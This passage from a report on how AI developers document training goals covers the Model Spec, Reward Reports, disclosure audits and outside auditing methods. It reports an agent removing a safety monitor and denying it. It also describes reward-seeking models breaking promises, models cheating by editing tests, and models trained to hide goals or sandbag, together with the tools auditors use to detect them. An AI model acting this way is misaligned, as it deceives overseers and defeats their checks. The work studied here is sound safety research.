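The Model Spec says almost nothing about how OpenAI trains its models. The company calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and deliberately leaves out the training recipe, which may change while the desired behaviour stays the same. This reasonably keeps the document readable, but readers can't check some of its promises from the document alone. For example, one section commits OpenAI to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. The best evidence that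 OpenAI does this would be the reward functions and their weightings.

OpenAI is also vague about who decides. Any employee can propose changes, dozens have written parts of the text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. The company says many changes came from public feedback. It does not name the people who approve a change or explain what happens if they disagree.

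OpenAI is more open about the Spec's accuracy. It usually writes the document to describe how models should behave up to three months ahead, and admits that its current models do not yet fully follow it. Training may lag behind the text, fail to cover unusual situations or accidentally teach the wrong thing. In March, the company released a set of tests that check models against as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Some departures from the Spec emerge in other ways. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, a week before the October update, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

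Several other developers that release weights have published statements of intended behaviour. The Apertus project has a Swiss AI Charter, and Microsoft, which releases the weights of its small Phi models, published a rulebook in September 2026. Anthropic, which does not release Claude's weights, has a constitution for Claude that emphasises character more than rules. DeepSeek's paper on R1 names helpfulness and harmlessness as aims but mainly describes methods. Neither the Linux Foundation's framework nor the Open Source AI Definition requires a behaviour specification.

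A company-wide specification is also less informative about a downloaded model than about a hosted one. OpenAI can retrain the models behind ChatGPT when it revises the Spec, but a copy of gpt-oss on someone's computer stays the same. Its user needs to know which version of the Spec, if any, OpenAI trained that model to follow.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a type of document about what a system optimises, called a Reward Report. Designers answer a set of questions before release and revisit them afterwards, recording what they chose to optimise, what benefits and risks they expected, and what happened.

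The proposal covers many systems besides chatbots. A navigation app sends drivers along different routes depending on whether it optimises for arrival time or fuel consumption. A social network that promotes posts likely to get "likes" has a different effect from one that promotes posts likely to attract long comments. In each case the prediction model could be the same, so a document about the model alone would not explain the difference.

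Gilbert and colleagues think a series of model cards would not solve this. Model cards do not explain why the designers chose a particular learning method, what they expected from it or what evidence would prove them wrong. They also describe a model at one moment, while a deployed system changes as developers retrain it and people adapt to it. If a chatbot's users give flattering answers a thumbs up and the developer trains on those ratings, the next version may flatter more, although nobody decided that it should. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want Reward Reports to be "living documents" that designers update throughout a system's life. They wrote sample reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic control project.

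The requirement to state what would count as failure is probably the most valuable part of the proposal. For example, a company might write down in advance that it expects a reward for pleasing users to leave accuracy unchanged. Outsiders can then test that prediction, and if accuracy falls, the company cannot easily claim that it had accepted the trade-off all along.

Reward Reports suit a hosted service better than an open-weight model. The company behind a service sees how people use it and can update the report, while a developer that publishes weights may never learn what happens to most copies. Anyone who trains the model further would have to write a new report on their changes and link it to the original.

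The questions also depend on honest answers. Gilbert and colleagues hope the reports will help outside monitors and regulators, but the designers would write the reports themselves. A company could describe its aims in flattering terms and leave out an awkward reward.

### What a record should hold

DeepSeek's paper explains its reward functions well but explains poorly what safety means. OpenAI's Model Spec explains the intended behaviour at length but leaves out the rewards. Gilbert and colleagues add the designers' reasons and expectations. Together, these sources suggest six things that a record of training goals should contain.

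- **Intended behaviour.** The developer should describe how the model ought to behave and which rule wins in a conflict. OpenAI's own standard is a good one: a reader should be able to write an answer that another reader recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules.
- **Data and labelling rules.** These include the filters for pretraining data, the full instructions for human labellers and the exact prompts for automated graders. The record should also explain which labels the developer threw away. DeepSeek, for example, kept only pairs of answers where the judge's average scores differed by more than 1, so its helpfulness model learned nothing from close calls.
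- **Reward functions and weightings.** A formula is not enough on its own. The reader also needs the scale of each score, the mix of prompts, the number of steps for which each reward applied, the value of β and the schedule for replacing the reference model.
- **Who decided, and why.** The developer should name the people or body that approved each important choice, the alternatives they considered and the evidence that would change their minds.
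- **Changes.** Each version of the record needs a date and a list of the models it applies to. Otherwise, people may judge an old model by rules that its developer wrote after training it.
- **Known departures.** The developer should list the rules that the model often breaks, with test results, and add new failures as they appear.

Most of this information already exists inside a company, because its engineers cannot run the training without the data rules, the reward code and the settings. The reasons for decisions are easier to lose if nobody writes them down at the time. The EU's AI Act already requires many providers to document what a model is designed to optimise for.

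Developers can reasonably object to publishing everything. Detailed safety guidelines could help people find requests that a model should refuse but doesn't, and competitors could copy a good set of rewards. A developer could address the first risk by publishing the rules and giving the most sensitive examples only to an auditor. DeepSeek, at least, accepted the second risk when it published most of its reward design.

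### When a model learns a different goal

Even a complete and honest record describes only what the developer trained for, which may differ from what the model learned. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and different habits can earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

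Their own study, a collaboration between the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, is about the more worrying possibility that a model might learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even if its developer wants something else. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

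Asking the model does not settle the matter, because a capable model may recognise the question as a test. A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete guide. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning had mentioned.

The researchers therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. In one version, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents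 with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each side preferred and never showed a model obeying, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

The design requires the two authorities to conflict. In early experiments, the researchers described only one authority's wishes at a time, and models treated those wishes as evidence about everyone else's. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style after reading that EU law required it, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. That reasoning can't explain a model's choice when the documents put the two authorities in direct conflict.

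To compare results, the researchers converted the rates into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and subtracted one copy's figure from the other's. Log-odds avoid the problem that percentages near 0% or 100% have little room to change.

They first checked the method on three versions of the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in nearly all comparisons. The exception was the version trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The original gpt-oss already favoured the grader, and versions of it often reverted to ranking OpenAI's policies above users' requests, much as the Model Spec's chain of command does.

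The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. Results changed little in comparisons that did not involve the grader, which suggests that the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to the documents in general.

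Coding style is harmless, so the researchers then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other described the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
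|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint broke its promise at nearly the same high rate before it had seen any documents, so the largest change was the fall to 9% after it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The model could keep its promises, but whether it did depended heavily on the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

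The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short coding problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated. For the open-weight Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned this way of cheating, so learning one way to game a grader seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

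This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does. The trend over time comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and was weaker on some of them than on others. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model OpenAI released. Fine-tuning on fake documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody measured. Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the trend, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, and found none adequate.

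The results make the list of known departures more important than it may seem. Suppose a developer writes that it trained a model to be honest and publishes a reward function that favors honesty. Both could be accurate even if the model is honest only when it predicts that a grader will reward honesty. More training on honesty may not fix this, because a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards already gets the highest score. A useful record would therefore report how the model behaves when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, preferably at several points in training. Outsiders can run some tests for such hidden goals on published weights, as the work on gpt-oss and Kimi shows, but they could not have found the trend in o3 without OpenAI's private checkpoints.

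## What documentation contains, and how complete it is

Most of what outsiders know about a model's training comes from documents that its developer wrote. Developers mainly use model cards, datasheets, technical reports and machine-readable lists of components. These forms were designed for purposes other than recording training goals, so a developer can fill one in carefully and still leave out much of how it made the model.

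### The four forms

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that models should come with a model card. Researchers had recently shown that commercial face-analysis systems made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, a gap that average accuracy figures hid. A model card therefore states what the model is for and gives separate test results for different groups of people. The original template has a section on training data, which developers may keep brief if they cannot share details. It lists the training method among basic facts such as the model's date and licence, and a developer can complete the card without explaining what the training rewarded.

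On Hugging Face, the model card is the first page a visitor sees, and developers write as much or as little in it as they like. A 2026 study by Pepe and colleagues, cited in *What Carries Forward?*, followed the documentation of Hugging Face models over time and found lasting gaps about datasets, bias, licences and terms of use.

Gebru and other colleagues had proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. Electronics manufacturers supply even simple components with a sheet describing their properties, but datasets had no equivalent. A datasheet explains why its creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and which uses to avoid. That makes it a natural place to record the instructions for workers who compare answers. But a model may be trained on dozens of datasets, and each datasheet covers only one. It usually leaves out how much of the dataset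 a particular developer used, how many times they trained the model on it, and what other data they used.

Technical reports grew out of academic papers and have no template. The best ones, such as the Olmo 3 and DeepSeek-R1 papers, contain more than any other form of documentation, but the developer chooses what to cover. When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to describe the model's size, hardware, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety. A developer can also skip the report. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, notes that Meta published none for Llama 4. Google published one for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers asked about the delay.

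Machine-readable lists come from software security. A "software bill of materials" names every component in a program, so a company can check within minutes whether it uses a library with a newly discovered flaw. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both have added fields for AI models and datasets since 2023. A computer can compare the lists for two releases and report every difference, which nobody can do reliably with two long reports. But the lists are better at naming parts than at explaining them. An entry for a preference dataset shows that the developer used it, but probably not which answers the labellers preferred or why.

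Many model cards on Hugging Face begin with a simpler block of machine-readable facts, such as the model's licence and which model it was built from. Even these are often missing. In *Open Source AI Discovery*, 58% of the sampled models had an "unknown" licence. Part of the problem is that there is no standard way to collect such facts, so some of the models' developers may have stated a licence elsewhere.

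European law has since added a public summary of training content, which has its own template and which a later section covers.

### An audit of 41 releases

Md Sakib Ul Islam and S M Mehedi Zaman, who wrote *What Carries Forward?*, checked how much developers had disclosed about pretraining in 41 model releases from 17 families. They used 24 yes-or-no criteria:

- seven on where the data came from
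- three on how the developer processed it
- five on its size, contents and availability
- four on computing power
- three on training stages, objectives and code
- one on whether the model derives from an earlier one
- one on overlap between the training data and the tests

ChatGPT searched the documents and proposed scores, and both researchers then checked every score against the sources. The second researcher could see the first one's decisions, so there is no measure of how often two people working independently would agree.

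No release met all 24 criteria. The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 points and the 14 open-source or reproducible ones averaged 16.07. The groups did not overlap, since the lowest open-source score was 14, for BLOOM, and the highest open-weight score was 10, for the first Llama and Falcon models.

Islam and Zaman warn that their method partly creates this gap. They counted a model as open-source if its developer gave substantial access to training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, and they also awarded points for some of the same things. Every open-source entry met the criteria for code access and for data that others could replicate, and no open-weight entry met either. Those two criteria alone account for 2 of the roughly 11 points between the averages.

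Another 3.7 points come from four criteria about licensed data and data from the developer's own users. A developer can satisfy these by stating that it used no such data, which is easy for a research project that trains on public datasets. A company that trains on its customers' conversations must disclose far more for the same points. Open-source developers do answer more of these questions, but the gap doesn't establish that opening a model makes a developer more forthcoming.

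Developers generally disclosed how much data they used, but not what was in it. Of the 41 entries, 37 stated the size of the training data, but only five of those also gave an adequate breakdown by language or subject. Disclosure can also change within one model family, as it did with Meta's Llama. For Llama 1, Meta listed seven sources with their shares, including 67% from the web archive Common Crawl and 4.5% each from GitHub, Wikipedia and books. For Llama 2, it described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, it gave shares for broad categories (50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text) without identifying the sources.

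Some entries scored zero on a criterion despite disclosing relevant information. None received credit for giving outsiders access to its data, although anyone can download Olmo's. The criterion requires the developer to name at least one independent organisation with direct access, and a public download link apparently does not count. No entry earned the point for reporting overlap between training data and tests either, because that requires a figure for every capability test. Llama 3.1 scored zero even though Meta reported its method and the overlap results for the most important benchmarks.

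### What the "objectives" criterion requires

In the audit, 37 of the 41 entries met the criterion for training goals, called "model objectives", but this criterion is very easy to satisfy. For each training stage, a developer only has to state what the stage is for, name the mathematical function it minimises, or publish test results from before and after it.

A developer therefore meets the criterion by writing that its model minimises next-token prediction error, but almost every language model does this in pretraining. Pretraining goals differ between models mainly in the choice of data, which developers document much less well.

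Islam and Zaman also gave no points for documentation of anything after pretraining, including instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, however well a developer described it. This was reasonable for a study of pretraining, since they didn't want a good account of the later stages to make up for a poor account of the base model. But a model card could pass without disclosing labelling instructions, reward functions or rules about refusals, so the 37 passes are no evidence that developers disclose them.

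The exclusion can also make a good report look worse than it is. DeepSeek published its reward rules for R1 in unusual detail, but that could not have raised its score here.

### Later releases often disclose less

Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases within ten model families. The later release scored lower in 11 pairs, higher in six and the same in seven.

| Family | Scores out of 24, earliest release first | Latest release in the audit |
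|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 | Llama 3.1 |
| Falcon | 10, 4, 7, 6 | Falcon H1 |
| Gemma (Google) | 5, 5, 4 | Gemma 3 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 | Qwen 3 |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 5, 9, 7, 3 | Phi-4 mini multimodal |
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
| Mistral | 1, 1, 3 | Ministral 3 |
| Olmo (Ai2) | 15, 17, 17 | Olmo 3 |
| K2 (LLM360) | 17, 15 | K2 V2 |
| Marin (Stanford) | 16, 16 | Marin 32B |

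DeepSeek's score declined gradually. With V3, DeepSeek lost credit for describing how and why it had processed its data, but gained a point for its hardware. It lost the hardware point with V3.2. With V4-Flash, it lost the point for explaining whether the model was derived from an earlier one. Each change alone would attract little attention, but the score for V4-Flash is half that of the company's first model.

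A developer could lose a point without withdrawing a document or starting to hide anything, because Islam and Zaman counted an older description only if the developer stated that it still applied to the new model. DeepSeek, for example, may have processed its data for V3 just as before without repeating the explanation. Either way, outsiders cannot safely assume that the old explanation applies to the new model.

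The totals can also hide changes. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but only 14 of those points were for the same things:

| Gained with Olmo 3 | Lost with Olmo 3 |
|---|---|
| The web crawler's name and how site owners can opt out | The total computation used in the final training run |
| The share of data from each subject area or type of source | Who provided the computers |
| The number and type of processors | Which earlier models, if any, the model derives from |

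A copyright lawyer or someone studying the model's knowledge would probably prefer the Olmo 3 documents, while someone estimating the environmental impact of training might need the missing information about computation, so an equal total doesn't help either reader much.

Ai2 could lose these points without becoming more secretive. A developer can earn the point for earlier models by stating that there were none, so omitting one sentence is enough to lose it. The computing criteria are also strict. The Olmo team reported how many days pretraining took and on how many GPUs, but the audit gives Olmo 3 no credit for the duration of training because that criterion also requires the total number of hardware-hours. Readers can estimate this total from the team's published cost, but the audit credits only explicit statements.

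The overall trend is suggestive but not conclusive. Islam and Zaman chose the releases, and families with more releases contribute more pairs. They also looked at the documents as they stood in 2026, when developers had had years to add information about older models but only months for some newer ones. Later releases could therefore look worse than they would if compared with earlier ones at the same age. Some pairs also compare different kinds of product, such as Phi-4 and a small multimodal version of it.

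### Company scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The audit's 24 criteria come from a larger project that covers whole companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their flagship models. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles the consequences.

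*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives companies a mean score of 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and was the only company that described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it. xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score at 14. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both companies publish their models' weights.

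The five developers whose flagship models are open-weight averaged 50 points, compared with about 35 for the other eight. Most of that advantage comes from IBM; without it, the open-weight average falls to about 39. AI21 Labs scored 66, but Meta scored 31, close to DeepSeek and Alibaba. Stanford HAI therefore distinguishes an open model, whose weights anyone can get, from a transparent company, which discloses how it works.

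Companies disclosed least about what went into their models. They averaged 9.2 of the 34 points for data, computing and other resources. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero in this area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored three or fewer. Nine of the 13 companies named the company that provided the computers, which was the most commonly disclosed item.

The index covers post-training better than Islam and Zaman's audit does. It has indicators for the instructions given to people who create training data, the abilities a developer optimised for in post-training, and the model behaviours the developer permits or prohibits. These are closer to a record of training goals, but none of the 100 indicators is specifically about reward functions or how a developer weighted them. The index also has the same undemanding criterion for objectives as the audit, but applies it to every training stage.

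The average fell from 58 in 2024, but much of the comparison is unreliable because the researchers rewrote the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made some of them harder. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report about themselves also fell, from 74% for the 2024 edition to 30% for 2025. The researchers had to compile reports for six of the 13 companies, with help from an AI agent, and could include only what was already public.

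There is still some direct evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, one of the highest-scoring companies, disclosed the computation, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The changes to the indicators cannot explain this drop in disclosure.

Two researchers independently scored each item in the index and agreed 89.4% of the time, which is good for judgements of this kind. The companies could then respond, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average as they clarified or added disclosures. A company that ignores the index may therefore score lower than an equally open company that responds. However, the process also made those extra disclosures public, which was its purpose.

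The index leaves out non-profit and academic developers, including Ai2 and the Apertus project, so it does not cover the best-documented open models. The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest.

### Mozilla's sixteen releases

Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases supplied the data recipe "the OSI definition asks for", but this finding is harder to interpret. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains two definitions, and the ten points printed with Mozilla's chart are from the older one, for software. Those points cover matters such as free redistribution, access to source code and discrimination against fields of work, and none mentions training data.

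A model therefore cannot fail those ten points for lacking a data recipe. That requirement comes from the Open Source AI Definition, which Mozilla probably had in mind when it printed the wrong list. If so, the finding still addresses the right question, but readers cannot use the ten points to check how Mozilla assessed each release.

The result also depends on which releases were chosen. In the letter that opens the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code, a description that fits Apertus. That model should easily pass a test for a data recipe, so it is presumably not among the sixteen. The result is good evidence that well-known open releases lack adequate data information, but not that all open releases do.

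Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (Mark Surman, 2026) presents a more careful framework for openness, which describes data, code, weights and documentation separately and doesn't set a correct level of openness. If Mozilla published its marks for the sixteen releases by component, with the test for each, outsiders could check them.

### Can a long document be useless?

Critics of documentation often object that a developer can write a hundred pages without disclosing anything that matters, and the Llama reports partly support this. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1 is several times longer than its paper on Llama 1, but scored 8 in the audit compared with 10 for the older paper. The extra pages have some value, since many describe post-training and safety tests, which the audit did not cover, but they do not include the sources of the data.

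Scoring systems have the same weakness. Wan and colleagues admit that earlier editions of their index gave points for disclosures "that were not useful". For example, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". The 2025 edition instead requires a list of the capabilities the company specifically optimised for during post-training, which is an improvement and much more relevant to training goals.

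Results also depend heavily on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 questions based on the AI Act's documentation requirements. The average was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%, and Apertus 70B came first with 38. Google's Gemma 2 and Microsoft's Phi-4 each scored 31, or 74%. In Islam and Zaman's audit, the same two models scored 5 and 7 out of 24, or 21% and 29%. Both sets of scores can be correct, because a developer may describe a model's uses and limits well and its pretraining data badly. A company could therefore truthfully advertise only the higher score.

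In the German scores, Apertus 8B got six points less than Apertus 70B, even though the project released both sizes together with a shared technical report. The difference may have less to do with what the project disclosed than with which pages the scorers read.

Supporters of fixed indicators can reply that a checklist makes omissions visible. A reader of DeepSeek's V3 paper would have little reason to notice that it leaves out an explanation given in an older paper. A scorer who has to answer the same question about every release will notice, and can publish the answer alongside those for other companies. The individual answers are more useful than the total score for spotting omissions, as in Olmo's case.

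This works only for subjects on the list. A company can score well without disclosing how it weighted helpfulness against safety if no indicator covers that, and it may put its effort into the items that earn points. Researchers can add new indicators, but then they lose the comparison with earlier years, as happened with the 2025 index. They could instead keep a fixed core of questions and report the results for new ones separately. Applying one set of criteria to old and new releases, as Islam and Zaman did, also preserves the comparison, but someone has to rescore the old releases.

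A checklist also cannot show whether a disclosure is true. Islam and Zaman did not inspect any training data. They scored only whether the developer's documents contain the required information, so a false statement about the sources would earn the same point as an accurate one.

Change logs help readers tell whether an old statement still holds. Islam and Zaman recommend that every release come with a short record of which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed and where to find the evidence. This would take a developer little effort. If DeepSeek had written that it processed the data for V3 in the same way as before, readers could have relied on the older paper. If it had written that the process was new but confidential, they would at least have known what was missing.

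Developers are not yet good at reporting changes to models after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on how well they disclose these changes, and they averaged 44.4% of the available points. Meta scored lowest with 8 points, and OpenAI scored highest with 23, or 62%. The clearest pattern in the study was that many of the companies omitted the same items.

People who download the weights avoid part of this problem, but many others use open models through hosting companies, which run the models on their own servers. *Silent Updates* also examined seven hosts. Six met three of the four criteria, and the main gaps were in disclosing changes to the underlying model and disclosing the use of quantisation. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely to save memory, which can alter the model's answers. A customer may therefore have an accurate model card for the original weights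 but not know how the host's version differs.

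## What outsiders can check with the weights, and what needs the data and code

Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims. They need only the weights to study how a model behaves. They usually need the training data to find out why it behaves that way, and they also need the code and checkpoints to confirm the explanation by experiment.

### Testing a fixed copy

A downloaded model does not change, so a second team can check the first team's results by putting the same questions to the same file. Partly for this reason, Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, advise researchers to start with small, open models. They consider replicability more pressing than benchmark scores when choosing a model, partly because developers can choose which benchmarks and competitors to report. Answers still vary between runs because models usually pick words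 partly at random, so testers need to ask each question many times.

Running a model locally also removes the software its developer puts around it. This matters in tests for political censorship, which can come from either the model or the software. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 through the company's API, asking it in Mandarin to comment on 646 politically sensitive topics as social issues in China. The API sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. This error probably comes from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, in which case a downloaded copy of R1 would not produce it.

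The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its parent agency, NIST, reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models tested. On one dataset, DeepSeek V3.1 echoed such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST describes Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which was tested separately, as highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

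CAISI is an American agency evaluating Chinese competitors' models, and its staff had to decide which narratives counted as misleading. Readers who distrust its judgement can at least download the same weights and run their own test.

CAISI could not trace DeepSeek's answers to particular training examples, because DeepSeek keeps its training data private. Indirect evidence suggests that training is responsible. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship carried over to smaller models trained to imitate it. A server filter cannot explain how those models behave when people run them on their own computers.

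This still leaves several possible causes. The model may have absorbed official positions from Chinese web pages during pretraining, or DeepSeek may have rewarded evasive answers under its unpublished safety guidelines. Where a developer publishes both the base model and the finished one, outsiders could test both to narrow down the training stage responsible, but they could not identify the documents or instructions.

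### Looking for a hidden goal

Testers who suspect political censorship know which subjects to raise, but a hidden goal is harder to find because nobody knows what to ask. To measure how well auditors can detect hidden goals, researchers train one into a model and challenge others to find it.

In a 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they score recipes higher for including chocolate. They then trained the model to hide its objective of pleasing those reward models. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. Some auditors failed even after tens of hours of work.

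This kind of exercise is hard to repeat, because auditors who have learned the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had it investigate 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or arguing against AI regulation. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit to it.

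The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
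| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the auditor writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering: the auditor alters the model's internal signals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The top three tools worked this well only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of inputs for them. When the agent had to write its own inputs, it did about as well as with ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the plain version of text completion, it never used it.

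All three tools work without examining the model's internals, but they require control over the exact text it receives. Anyone who downloads the weights has this control, which chat apps generally don't offer. At least with current methods for studying a model's internals, the main benefit of having the weights may therefore be the freedom to test the model in unusual ways.

Those methods did help in some cases. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. One version of the model opposed AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, it succeeded in eight. However, it succeeded in 15 with prefilling and 15 with text completion. Honesty steering was misleading, because the altered models often claimed to have faults they didn't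 have.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and been trained less strongly not to confess it. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. Nobody knows which group a commercial model with a hidden goal would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even their hardest models may be too easy a test, since narrow fine-tuning can leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually.

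All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. An exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), did include harmless models. Auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. After up to 160 person-hours, they had classified only one model correctly, missing one of the two underperforming models and accusing all three harmless ones. When they could also train the models, which requires the weights or an equivalent service, they classified two of the five correctly. One exercise with five models cannot establish an error rate, but the result is poor given how much time and access the auditors had.

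A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden goal. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance of one and uses a method that finds 22% of hidden goals and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 8%. With a method that finds 58% of them, it falls to about 4.5%. Real methods do raise false alarms, and the success rates for planted behaviours may not apply to other models.

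### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors who also have the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, feed the same ordinary web text to both versions and compare their logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. For each token v they calculate:

change in v = (logit of v in the fine-tuned model) − (logit of v in the base model)

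At each position in the text, the researchers list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, and count which tokens appear on these lists most often. They recommend using about 1,000 passages and the first 30 positions in each. For example, a model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in text on other subjects. The increase can be far too small to affect what the model writes, so ordinary testing would miss it.

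They tried this on a public replica of the model from the 2025 exercise and found words related to at least a third of its 52 false beliefs. The list included "chocolate", the programming language "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. Many of the top entries were forms of "AI", which pointed to the beliefs' common theme. Spanish text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers that English text had not revealed.

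This is less conclusive for an auditor than it sounds, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs and could match the words to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would still have to guess that the model added chocolate to recipes because it thought a grader would like it. But the word is a good lead, and they recommend the method as one of the first steps in an audit. The method works only if the developer publishes the earlier version, which is a practical reason to ask for a checkpoint from every stage.

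Another method uses further training to reveal hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adjusts a few parameters using a short, fixed set of prompts and answers. In controlled tests, hidden behaviours then appeared even though the auditors did not know what would normally trigger them. Nobody has yet compared the method properly with other auditing methods.

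### Searching the training data

With the training data, an outsider can look for the source of an answer directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool Ai2 built for this. The tool searches all the training data of the largest Olmo 2 model, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, for passages that match the model's answer word for word.

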